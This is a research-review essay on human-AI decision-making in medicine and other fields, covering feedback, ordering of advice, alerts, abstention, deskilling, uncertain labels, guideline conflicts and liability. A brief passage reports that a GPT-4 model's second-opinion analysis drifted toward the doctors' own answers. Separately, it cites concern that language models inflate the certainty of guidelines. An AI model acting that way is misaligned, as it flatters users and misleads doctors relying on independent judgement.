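Most of the experiments behind the first average gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed all 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had used. Participants typically came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without being told whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the correct answer.

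Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback, using the same measure as before. A positive number means the pair did better than the better of its two members working alone. The brackets give 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | With feedback | Without feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
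| **All studies** | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| **Studies in which the AI explained its answers** | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The clearest result is that the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone when the AI gave explanations and nobody told participants who had been right. With both explanations and feedback, the estimated difference between the pair and the better of the two is positive, but zero is well within the interval. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

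A plausible reason for this pattern is that explanations can help experts recognize unreliable results if they later find out which results were wrong. Suppose the infection tool shows a doctor that its positive result rests mostly on the dipstick. If she later sees the cultures, she can learn that such results are often wrong. If she never sees them, the explanation may only make the tool more convincing. This might also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

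But the reanalysis doesn't prove that feedback caused the better results, because it compares different studies, with different tasks and different AI, and none of the experiments gave feedback to only some participants. Only 24 results come from conditions with both explanations and feedback, seemingly from just four papers, on tasks such as predicting reoffending and judging the tone of beer reviews. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature of the studies, and the direction of the effect never changed, but features that nobody recorded could still explain the effect.

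The effect could also be larger than the estimates. Most papers report only an average over the whole session, including the early cases, before participants had learned anything. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people moved towards a better AI over time if they had useful signals to learn from.

This kind of feedback is easy to provide for urinary infections, because culture results come back within days. It is almost impossible to provide in child protection, where the lack of clear feedback also keeps intuition from becoming trustworthy. Even prompt feedback can fail, as it did for the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, who would have had to compare recovery rates from memory. A clinic could make that comparison for its doctors by sending them a monthly count of how often they were right, and how often the tool was, when the two disagreed.

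### Whether the AI goes first

Many people would expect experts to think more independently if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors, who worked through up to six written cases about real patients. In one group, 27 doctors could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first wrote down their own answers using ordinary reference sources, then gave the model both the case and their answers. The model produced its own analysis and a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's.

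Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). In Liu and colleagues' review of clinical studies, clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first.

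Part of the AI-first advantage may come from a flaw in the AI-second procedure. The model had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but in the transcripts its analysis seemed to move closer to those answers. A doctor who had missed something was then more likely to get a second opinion that missed it too. A clinic can avoid this by giving the model only the case and comparing the answers afterwards.

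Both groups gained more than the physicians in the earlier GPT-4 trial, who missed most of the model's benefit. Everett and colleagues had a facilitator show every doctor how to paste in the whole case, so they did not have to work out what to ask. The order may matter less than whether the model gets the full case and the doctor reads a direct comparison.

The model alone scored at least 87%, well above the doctors' 75%, so anything that drew doctors towards its answers was likely to raise their scores. A weaker model would give a different result. Suppose a doctor and an AI would disagree on 100 cases, with one of them right in each. Seeing the AI's answer first leads the doctor to adopt it in 70 cases instead of 50, and she is equally likely to adopt it whether it is right or wrong. This raises her number of correct answers from 50 to 54 if the AI is right in 60 of the cases, but lowers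 it from 50 to 46 if the AI is right in only 40.

Letting the doctor go first also preserves a record of her own judgement, a benefit that a trial of accuracy can't measure. A hospital needs that record if it wants to audit her overrides or combine her answers with the model's by formula. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors saw the analysis. The same count was impossible for the doctors who saw the analysis first, because they had no earlier answers to compare.

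### Alerts and recommendations

An AI system can also flag that a decision needs care without recommending what the expert should decide. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared such flags with direct recommendations in a study of about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, the AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked the same moments as important. The players also played some games without help.

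Recommendations and alerts were both better than no help. Recommendations improved the move at hand more than alerts did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. After an alert, players also played the following moves better. Strong players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from the alert alone, while weaker players benefited less from alerts and often needed to be shown the move.

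The researchers believe that recommendations interrupted the players' thinking and reduced their effort. Another possible cause is that a player who follows a recommendation ends up in a position she would not have chosen and may not understand. The two causes would need different remedies in a hospital. If a doctor who accepts an AI's treatment plan stops thinking about the patient, an alert might serve her better than a plan. If she keeps thinking but doesn't know what the plan is meant to achieve, the AI should give its reasons along with the plan.

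In Lebovitz and colleagues' study, the circles that lung radiologists found worth checking worked like alerts. Alerts are less useful in ambiguous cases. A strong chess player who knows that a position is critical can often find the right move by thinking longer, but a breast radiologist can look longer at a worrying spot and still not know whether it is malignant. The chess AI's alerts were also extremely accurate, whereas a hospital's alerts include false alarms.

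### Systems that sometimes withhold advice

False alarms and needless advice take up attention even when each one takes only seconds. One remedy is for the AI to advise on some cases and abstain on others. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's willingness to take the advice they get in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 455 participants online, and each made eight personal finance decisions, such as which debt to pay off first or how to invest. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they had been right.

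For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The rest got advice on all six. The study then measured how often people switched to the AI's suggestion on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated themselves as financially skilled (top 30%)** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

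The small drop among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in the self-rated experts' interest in advice more than it raised their interest. When their first answer was wrong, self-rated experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Acceptance did not fall among those whose AI sometimes abstained. All of the advice was sound, so bad advice can't explain why acceptance fell among those who always got it.

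Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to lower mental effort. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, presumably because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own opinions. But in the researchers' analysis, lower effort accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so either most of the effect has another cause or their questionnaire measured effort poorly.

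These "experts" were members of the public with a high opinion of their financial skill. Actual accuracy on the tasks did not predict who responded well to abstention, so a hospital can't assume its most capable doctors would react the same way. The AI also abstained at random, although participants had been told it would give advice when this was likely to help. A real system would abstain mostly when it was unsure, so a doctor could infer from the missing advice that the case is hard. She might also think nothing is wrong, which would be dangerous if she were tired and the system had abstained because it could not read the scan.

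### Checking research with and without AI

In a study outside medicine, AI help was associated with worse results on the part of the job that required the most judgement. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published social science. Each team had seven hours to reproduce some of a paper's results from the original data and code, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the paper or the code themselves.

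| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams that reproduced the results** | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| **Major errors found per team** | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| **Minor errors found per team** | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with AI help found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. A major error was one that could affect the paper's conclusions, such as a wrongly defined variable. The teams with AI help were also no faster at reproducing the results. The differences in how many minor errors the teams found could be due to chance.

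The events took place between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Current models are far better at running and debugging code, so the 37% is mainly of historical interest. The comparison between the first two columns may be less dated, because it concerns how people behave when they have help. Teams with ChatGPT may have checked what it pointed out and read less of the code themselves. In interviews afterwards, AI-assisted participants said they had given ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files, and kept control of the main ideas. This suggests they were still thinking for themselves, but they already knew the results when they were interviewed.

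The gap in major errors is also less certain than the averages suggest. The number of major errors found varied widely between teams, and a few teams that found many could have raised the average for those without AI. When Brodeur and colleagues counted only the errors they had known about beforehand, AI-assisted teams missed about 4 percentage points more of them than teams without AI, a difference that chance could explain. Organisations still have reason to measure major errors separately, because AI-assisted teams did about as well as the others on nearly every other measure in the study.

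### Whether regular use erodes skill

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, while professionals may use the same system for years. An expert can override a wrong answer only if she can still judge the case herself, and she might lose that ability if the AI usually does it for her. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, from four Polish colonoscopy clinics.

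In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen as the camera passes. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, because patients of doctors who find adenomas more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

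*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors with an average of about 28 years in practice. Their clinics introduced AI software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

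The clinics' work changed in other ways at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether chance alone determined which patients came on days without AI.

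The results on days with AI make it more plausible that the mix of patients changed. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% before they had it. If the software helps at all, something else must have lowered the rate. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the software made up for only half the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

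Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation. They point out that randomised trials of such software may exaggerate its benefit if doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But most of the drop came from the two clinics with the highest initial rates, where the rate fell from about 35% to 25%. In the other two, it fell from about 22% to 20%. After an unusually good three months, clinics tend to do less well in the next three even if nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the drop.

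Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors' attention may have changed rather than their skill. In arguing that time alone doesn't explain the result, Budzyń and colleagues say that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in a few months. Attention could change faster. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes moved over less of the screen when the software was on. Doctors might carry that habit over to days without the software, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

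### What happened in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table compares the colonoscopies performed without AI in the two studies.

| | Poland | Norway |
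|---|---|---|
| **Doctors** | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| **When they worked without AI again** | On some days, while still using it on others | After they had stopped using it |
| **What counted as a find** | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm, as judged by eye |
| **Rate before AI** | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
| **Rate after exposure to AI** | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |

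Chance could explain the changes in both Norwegian groups. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they used the software (39.5%), but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well afterwards as before. The experienced doctors did not clearly benefit from the software at any point.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between. The less experienced doctors had gained an average of about 17 months of practice by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Some of them also performed very few examinations in that phase, in one case only 14.

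The two studies could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. It may also be limited to small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same before and after. If the effect is limited to small growths, doctors were missing ones that matter less, though some would have become dangerous in time.

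Neither study can establish the cause, because neither compared its doctors over the same months with similar doctors who had never used AI. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the software from changes in patients, workload or experience. A Japanese study has the same weakness. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal", and Pedersen and colleagues report that the doctors' results without AI held up after the software arrived. But the study ran for three years, so the doctors had time to improve for other reasons.

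Trainees may respond to AI differently from doctors who learned without it, since they could gain a skill from using it or fail to develop one. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with computer-aided detection later performed better colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

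A better study would introduce the software at different clinics in a random order, so that results from clinics still waiting for it could show what would have happened without it. The study would need about 3,400 examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%, and more to account for differences between doctors.

Such a study would still measure only how well doctors find growths without help. To override a system, doctors must also notice its mistakes while using it. Researchers could test that by collecting recordings in which the software had missed a growth and showing them, with the software's marks, to doctors who had used it for a year and to doctors who had just started. They would then count how many of the missed growths each group found.

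## What counts as the right answer when experts disagree

An AI system's accuracy figure is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. If a mammogram shows a suspicious spot, the label can come from a biopsy, so the figure shows how often the system was right about the disease. For the social worker's file, a developer would probably ask several experts and record the majority's answer, in which case the figure shows only how often the system agreed with most of them.

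Biopsies also have weaknesses, since pathologists sometimes disagree about the results and doctors take samples only from patients they already suspect have the disease. But unlike a vote among experts, a biopsy can show that the whole panel is wrong.

### How a majority vote scores the minority

Suppose five social workers read the same 100 files and split three to two on every one. If the majority's answer becomes the label, the two dissenters on each file count as wrong, and the social workers score 60% on average. A model that always predicts the majority's answer scores 100%, so its developer can report that it beats experts by 40 percentage points.

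Now suppose we learn years later that the majority was right about 60 of the families. The model was then right 60% of the time. Three of the five social workers were right on each of those 60 files, and two were right on each of the other 40, so the social workers' average accuracy was 52% and the model's real lead was eight points.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that experts can almost never score highly on a test unless its labels are nearly certain, and that when the labels are very uncertain, an expert may do no better than someone who answers at random. On yes-or-no cases, a coin toss matches the majority of experts 50% of the time. A typical expert matches it 95% of the time where 95% of experts agree, but only 55% of the time where they split 55 to 45. A poor score on ambiguous cases is therefore weak evidence that a doctor or a model lacks skill.

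The score also depends on how many ambiguous cases the test contains. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 318 cases whose photographs three dermatologists had all found good enough to judge, but only 78 were usable because of how the public dataset stores its labels. The dermatologists were less confident about those 78 than about the other 240, and suggested more diagnoses for each. Someone comparing scores on the 78 cases with scores from an easier set could mistake a difference in the cases for a difference in the models.

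### Five tools that disappointed a hospital

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really "True"?*, Lebovitz and colleagues followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, as they decided which AI tools a large US hospital should adopt. Over 11 months in 2019, the managers examined five tools with impressive published results and tried each on the hospital's own cases. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the labels.

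| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancer on mammograms** | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| **Cancer on breast ultrasound** | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| **Bone age** | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| **Urgent chest X-rays** | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses from four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
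| **Borders of brain tumours** | 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' outlines, revised by a neuroradiologist | One neuroradiologist's outlines |

All five tools did worse than the managers expected. The managers looked into why and found that the published figures were based on a poor imitation of their own work. The radiologists whose readings helped to evaluate the mammogram tool had seen only the current image, because the tool's developers wanted people and AI to have the same information. In practice, a radiologist who didn't look at a patient's earlier mammograms would be committing malpractice.

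The paper treats those readings as labels, but it also reports that the mammogram tool's labels were biopsies. If the labels were biopsies, the human score that the tool beat by 0.11 probably came from the readings. The tool's accuracy would then be more credible than its lead over radiologists, who might have done better with the earlier images.

The hospital's trials had the same problem. Its labels for mammograms were weaker than the developers', so some of the tool's apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. One manager said the model was wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others. If a tool does poorly when tested against one person's opinion, the result can't show which of them to trust.

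Labels can also reflect a choice about what the tool is for. The managers relabeled an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the tool would move up the queue.

The brain tumour tool included half the scalp in one outline. But when the managers projected one of their own outlines on the screen, they found patchy areas in it and disagreed about how to draw the border. The field has several standards for drawing the border, and they give different results.

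The hospital still took three tools further, for bone age, brain tumours and chest X-rays. The chest tool only sorted the queue, so a doctor would read every image. For brain tumours, one manager thought the current method was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement". Without a good standard, nobody could check that claim. A tool that draws a tumour's border the same way every time could still help doctors see whether the tumour is growing, even if they would dispute exactly where the border is.

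Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that human experts must have the final say where knowledge is highly uncertain. Their evidence supports distrust of the published scores, but it doesn't show that the experts make better decisions, because without a standard for the right answer, the experts are as hard to evaluate as the AI tools. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) gives managers advice that is easier to accept, which is to examine the labels behind a tool's performance report instead of relying on the report alone.

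### Keeping the disagreement in the label

Developers who have only experts' opinions can at least avoid throwing most of them away. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, worked with photographs of skin problems and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had listed the conditions they considered plausible for each case and ranked them by confidence. Here are six dermatologists' lists for one patient:

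| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| **B** | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
| **C** | Haemangioma | Melanoma, ordinary mole or bruising (tied) | |
| **D** | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag (tied) | | |
| **E** | Melanoma | | |
| **F** | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

The usual method gives a first choice 1 point, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3, and tied conditions share the points. Haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels, gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.83, and melanoma gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.33. Haemangioma therefore becomes the label with only 33% of all the points, although melanoma has 27% and is on five of the six lists. If dermatologist F had swapped their first two choices, the label would have been melanoma. Evaluation against the haemangioma label counts "melanoma"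 as a wrong answer and "haemangioma" as a right one, even from a model that never considers a dangerous cancer.

Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with many possible ones. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Choose how far to trust the dermatologists.
2. Generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, each compatible with the lists. Haemangioma is the most likely condition in some sets and melanoma in others.
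3. Score the model against each set and average the results.

The label is less certain when the sets agree less on the most likely condition. For the patient above, a model whose three suggestions included only one of the two leading conditions had the most likely condition in 70% of the sets, while a model that suggested both had it in all of them.

At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had clearly uncertain labels. A model's accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which plausible labels the researchers used, and scoring against single labels usually made models look better than they were. Models did much worse when they also had to identify the second and third most likely conditions, and sometimes a different model performed best. If a hospital chooses between two models based on a one-point difference in accuracy, its choice may therefore depend on which labels the researchers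 happened to use.

Sorting the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk removed some of the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. This makes it hard to measure a model's accuracy on high-risk patients, because the experts disagree about who those patients are.

The method's results depend on how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. The researchers have to assume a level of trust, so they repeated the analysis at several levels. The probabilities also describe what the dermatologists think, and all six could be wrong about the patient's condition.

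The same problem affects systems that return a short list of diagnoses designed to contain the right one a fixed share of the time. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz, 2023) shows that when developers use majority votes to set the lists' length, the lists leave out too many of the experts' answers. Lists designed to include those answers 72% of the time fell short by 10% on average.

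### Where the guidelines conflict

Medical guidelines can conflict, even though they seem a firmer standard than a vote. In a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the family doctor Dean Ariel, the AI researcher Guy Laban and a colleague tested six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They used 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against needless tests and treatments. For each recommendation, they wrote ten scenarios in which doctors should hold back and five in which they should act, according to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*. For instance, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with new back pain at night and a history of breast cancer may.

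Each model answered all 225 scenarios three times, for a total of 4,050 answers. The models advised against necessary care in 0.6% of the relevant answers and recommended unnecessary care in 5.4%. In 8 of the 15 areas, they never recommended unnecessary care.

Most of the errors came from two areas. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports that the models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of answers about small thyroid nodules that doctors had found by chance. Each area had 180 answers where the test was unnecessary, so these rates amount to 51 and 77 answers, together almost nine-tenths of the roughly 146 unnecessary recommendations in the study. In the other 13 areas, the rate was below 1%.

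Not all of these recommendations are clearly errors. The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give different advice about scanning such nodules, so a model could follow one organization's advice and be marked wrong under the other's. Most of the unnecessary electrocardiograms were for patients who reported palpitations, which might persuade a cautious doctor to order one. Ariel said that the models stumbled "primarily where we doctors ourselves hesitate".

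The models also varied widely around the average. In the disputed cases, one model recommended the unnecessary test in under 10% of its answers and another in 80%. A model seldom changed its recommendation when the researchers asked again, according to an interview with Ariel in the Israeli outlet ynet (*שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*). A doctor who gets the same answer from one model three times may therefore think the question is settled, even though another model would just as consistently advise the opposite.

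The study used single questions about standardised patients, so it can't show what happens in a long conversation with someone who insists on a scan. According to *AI y tế 'thà chữa thừa còn hơn bỏ sót'*, on the Vietnamese site Báo Mới, another AI system graded the answers before doctors reviewed them. This might have affected the exact percentages, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 10% to 80%.

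### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A doctor who doesn't know that the guidelines conflict could still recognise that she is unsure. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less likely to admit that they are unsure. They asked 3,132 members of the public, across five experiments, six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could see advice from an AI model, and the researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong.

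In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the last two experiments, in which these participants got a reminder of the payments at every question.

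| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI on request, no money at stake** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| **AI on request, money at stake** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **AI shown automatically, no money at stake** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **AI shown automatically, money at stake** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in ones people would have left blank. They were also more confident. In an experiment that measured confidence from 0 to 100, the average with no money at stake was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

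Putting money at stake helped a little. When AI was available on request, people who could lose money asked for it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who couldn't, and they declined to answer more often. But they still answered far too readily. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Based on the second row of the table, people with AI would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

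Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used bad advice, so their results can't show how AI affects accuracy in general. With a model that is usually right, fewer people saying "I don't know" would be an improvement. Participants had no information about the model's record. If they assumed it was usually right, answering was reasonable, even though the advice turned out to be wrong.

Film trivia is uncertain rather than ambiguous, since someone can check the answer by watching the film. Nobody has shown that doctors react the same way to cases on which specialists disagree, and doctors have much more than 10 cents at stake. Hospitals still have reason to test this, because the effect remained in the experiments when advice appeared unrequested, as it does in many hospital systems.

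### How to find a disagreement that one model hides

The easiest check is to ask a second model. If one model recommends the thyroid scan in 10% of such cases and another in 80%, and their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree about 74% of the time. Each disagreement gives the doctor a reason to look at the guidelines. Two such models that both recommend the scan in 10% of cases will disagree only 18% of the time, so the choice of models matters. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* describes a test in which some AI models reviewed another's advice, and combinations of different types of model gave the safest results.

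Even so, models trained on the same medical literature can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A majority vote among them would also recreate the problem with the labels, and a doctor learns more by asking why one model's answer differs from the others.

A system could also report the disagreement. If its developers kept the dermatologists' separate lists, it could tell a doctor that experts were divided on similar cases and that most of them considered melanoma. A language model could name the two thyroid guidelines and explain what each advises, but doctors shouldn't count on it to do so unprompted. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* raises the concern that language models turn a guideline's weak, conditional recommendations into definite advice. Mass General Brigham reports that the 21 models its researchers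 tested did better with complete information but were poor at listing alternative diagnoses when information was lacking, which is when a doctor most needs the list. An AI might also help by withholding advice when experts are divided, if it tells the doctor why.

When experts disagree because they lack facts, the best remedy is more evidence. Stutz and colleagues discussed their least certain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs and only a little to mistakes. A larger panel looking at the same photographs would not have supplied the missing information, but a biopsy might have. When guidelines conflict about whether to scan a harmless-looking nodule, the dispute is partly about how to weigh a missed cancer against needless worry and treatment. More facts about the nodule may not resolve it, so the doctor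 should ask the patient which risk matters more to them.

A second human opinion will not always reveal that specialists disagree. If 60% of specialists favour one reading and 40% the other, two chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, and the doctor may wrongly conclude that the case is clear. With a third specialist, the chance that all of them agree falls to 28%. These figures assume that each specialist judges the case without seeing the others' answers or the AI's. The specialists should give reasons that the doctor can check.

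None of this is worth doing if both readings lead to the same action. The six dermatologists disagreed about the diagnosis, but five of them listed melanoma, so the patient's doctor has good reason to order a biopsy without waiting for them to agree. The social worker has no equivalent test. If she and a colleague still disagree about the mother's missed appointments after checking the mother's shifts, they should record both opinions in the file. Anyone who later uses the file to train a model can then see that the label was in dispute.

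## Who answers for the decision, and how that shapes the use of AI

A doctor who uses AI can be blamed for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. If she follows a wrong one and the patient is harmed, a lawyer can ask why she trusted the software over her own training. In the other case, the lawyer can ask why she ignored a warning on her screen. The risk of blame can influence her decision long before any lawsuit.

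### How negligence law judges a doctor

A doctor is not negligent just because a patient comes to harm. Courts compare what the doctor did with the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains how English courts apply this standard. In the leading case, Bolam (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors disagreed about these precautions, but the court found no negligence because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted treatment without them. In Bolitho (1997), the House of Lords clarified that such an opinion must also have a logical basis.

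This test protects doctors in ambiguous cases, because two doctors can make opposite choices and both meet the standard. A doctor who overrides an AI can defend herself, even if the AI is more accurate on average, by showing that other responsible doctors would have done the same for sound reasons.

The standard can change as practice changes. If most family doctors came to use an infection tool, a doctor who didn't consult it might have to explain why. A duty to consult the tool would still be different from a duty to follow it. Berz argues that accuracy alone creates neither duty. The hospital must first have approved the tool, and the doctor needs to know enough about how it was tested, and about each result, to judge whether the result applies to her patient.

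*Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) compares two simplified liability rules, using the example of a doctor choosing between the standard dose of a cancer drug and a higher, nonstandard one. Under the first rule, which Dai and Singh consider close to current US law, the doctor is protected from liability if she gives the standard treatment. Under the second, she is protected if she follows the AI's recommendation.

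| AI recommends | Doctor prescribes | Liable for harm under the first rule | Liable for harm under the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Standard | No | No |
| **Standard** | Nonstandard | Yes | Yes |
| **Nonstandard** | Standard | No | Yes |
| **Nonstandard** | Nonstandard | Yes | No |

The second rule would discourage doctors from using private information. Suppose the AI recommends the higher dose, but the doctor learns something at the bedside that favours the standard one. If she gives the standard dose and the patient does badly, she is liable, however good her reason was.

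### When a doctor would choose to use AI

Dai and Singh built an economic model to work out which patients a doctor would use AI for under these rules. Let α be the chance, in the doctor's judgement, that the standard plan is right for the patient, and ρ the AI's accuracy. D is how much better off the patient is with the right plan than with the wrong one, and c is what using AI costs the patient, for example in privacy or higher premiums. A doctor who cares only about the patient uses AI when:

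1 − ρ + c/D ≤ α < ρ − c/D

If the AI is right 80% of the time, D is 100 points and c is 5, she uses the AI when α is between 25% and 75%. Outside that range, she is already sure enough that the AI would gain her less than the 5 points she gives up to use it.

The doctor in the model also cares about lawsuits and income. The table applies Dai and Singh's formulas for the first rule to invented numbers, adding one concern at a time. The doctor gives her own interests as much weight as the patient's. If the nonstandard plan causes harm, she expects to lose 50 points through liability. The loss rises to 70 if the AI recommended the standard plan and falls to 30 if it recommended the nonstandard one.

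| What the doctor considers | She uses AI when the chance that the standard plan is right is |
|---|---|
| **Only the patient** | 25% to 75% |
| **The patient and liability** | 17% to 71% |
| **Also a fee of 6 points for using AI** | Below 8% or above 13% |
| **Also a profit of 90 points from the nonstandard plan** | Below 8% or above 41% |

Liability alone only slightly changes which patients the doctor uses AI for. She stops using it for some who probably need the standard plan, because it might recommend the nonstandard plan, which could get her sued. She starts using it for some who probably need the nonstandard plan, because its support for that plan would help her in court.

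The fee makes a bigger difference. It exceeds the cost to the patient by one point, so she now uses AI even when she is almost certain, collects the fee and ignores the result. With the large profit added, she also avoids AI for patients between 25% and 41%, even though it would have helped them, because she wants to prescribe the profitable plan without a record of the AI advising against it.

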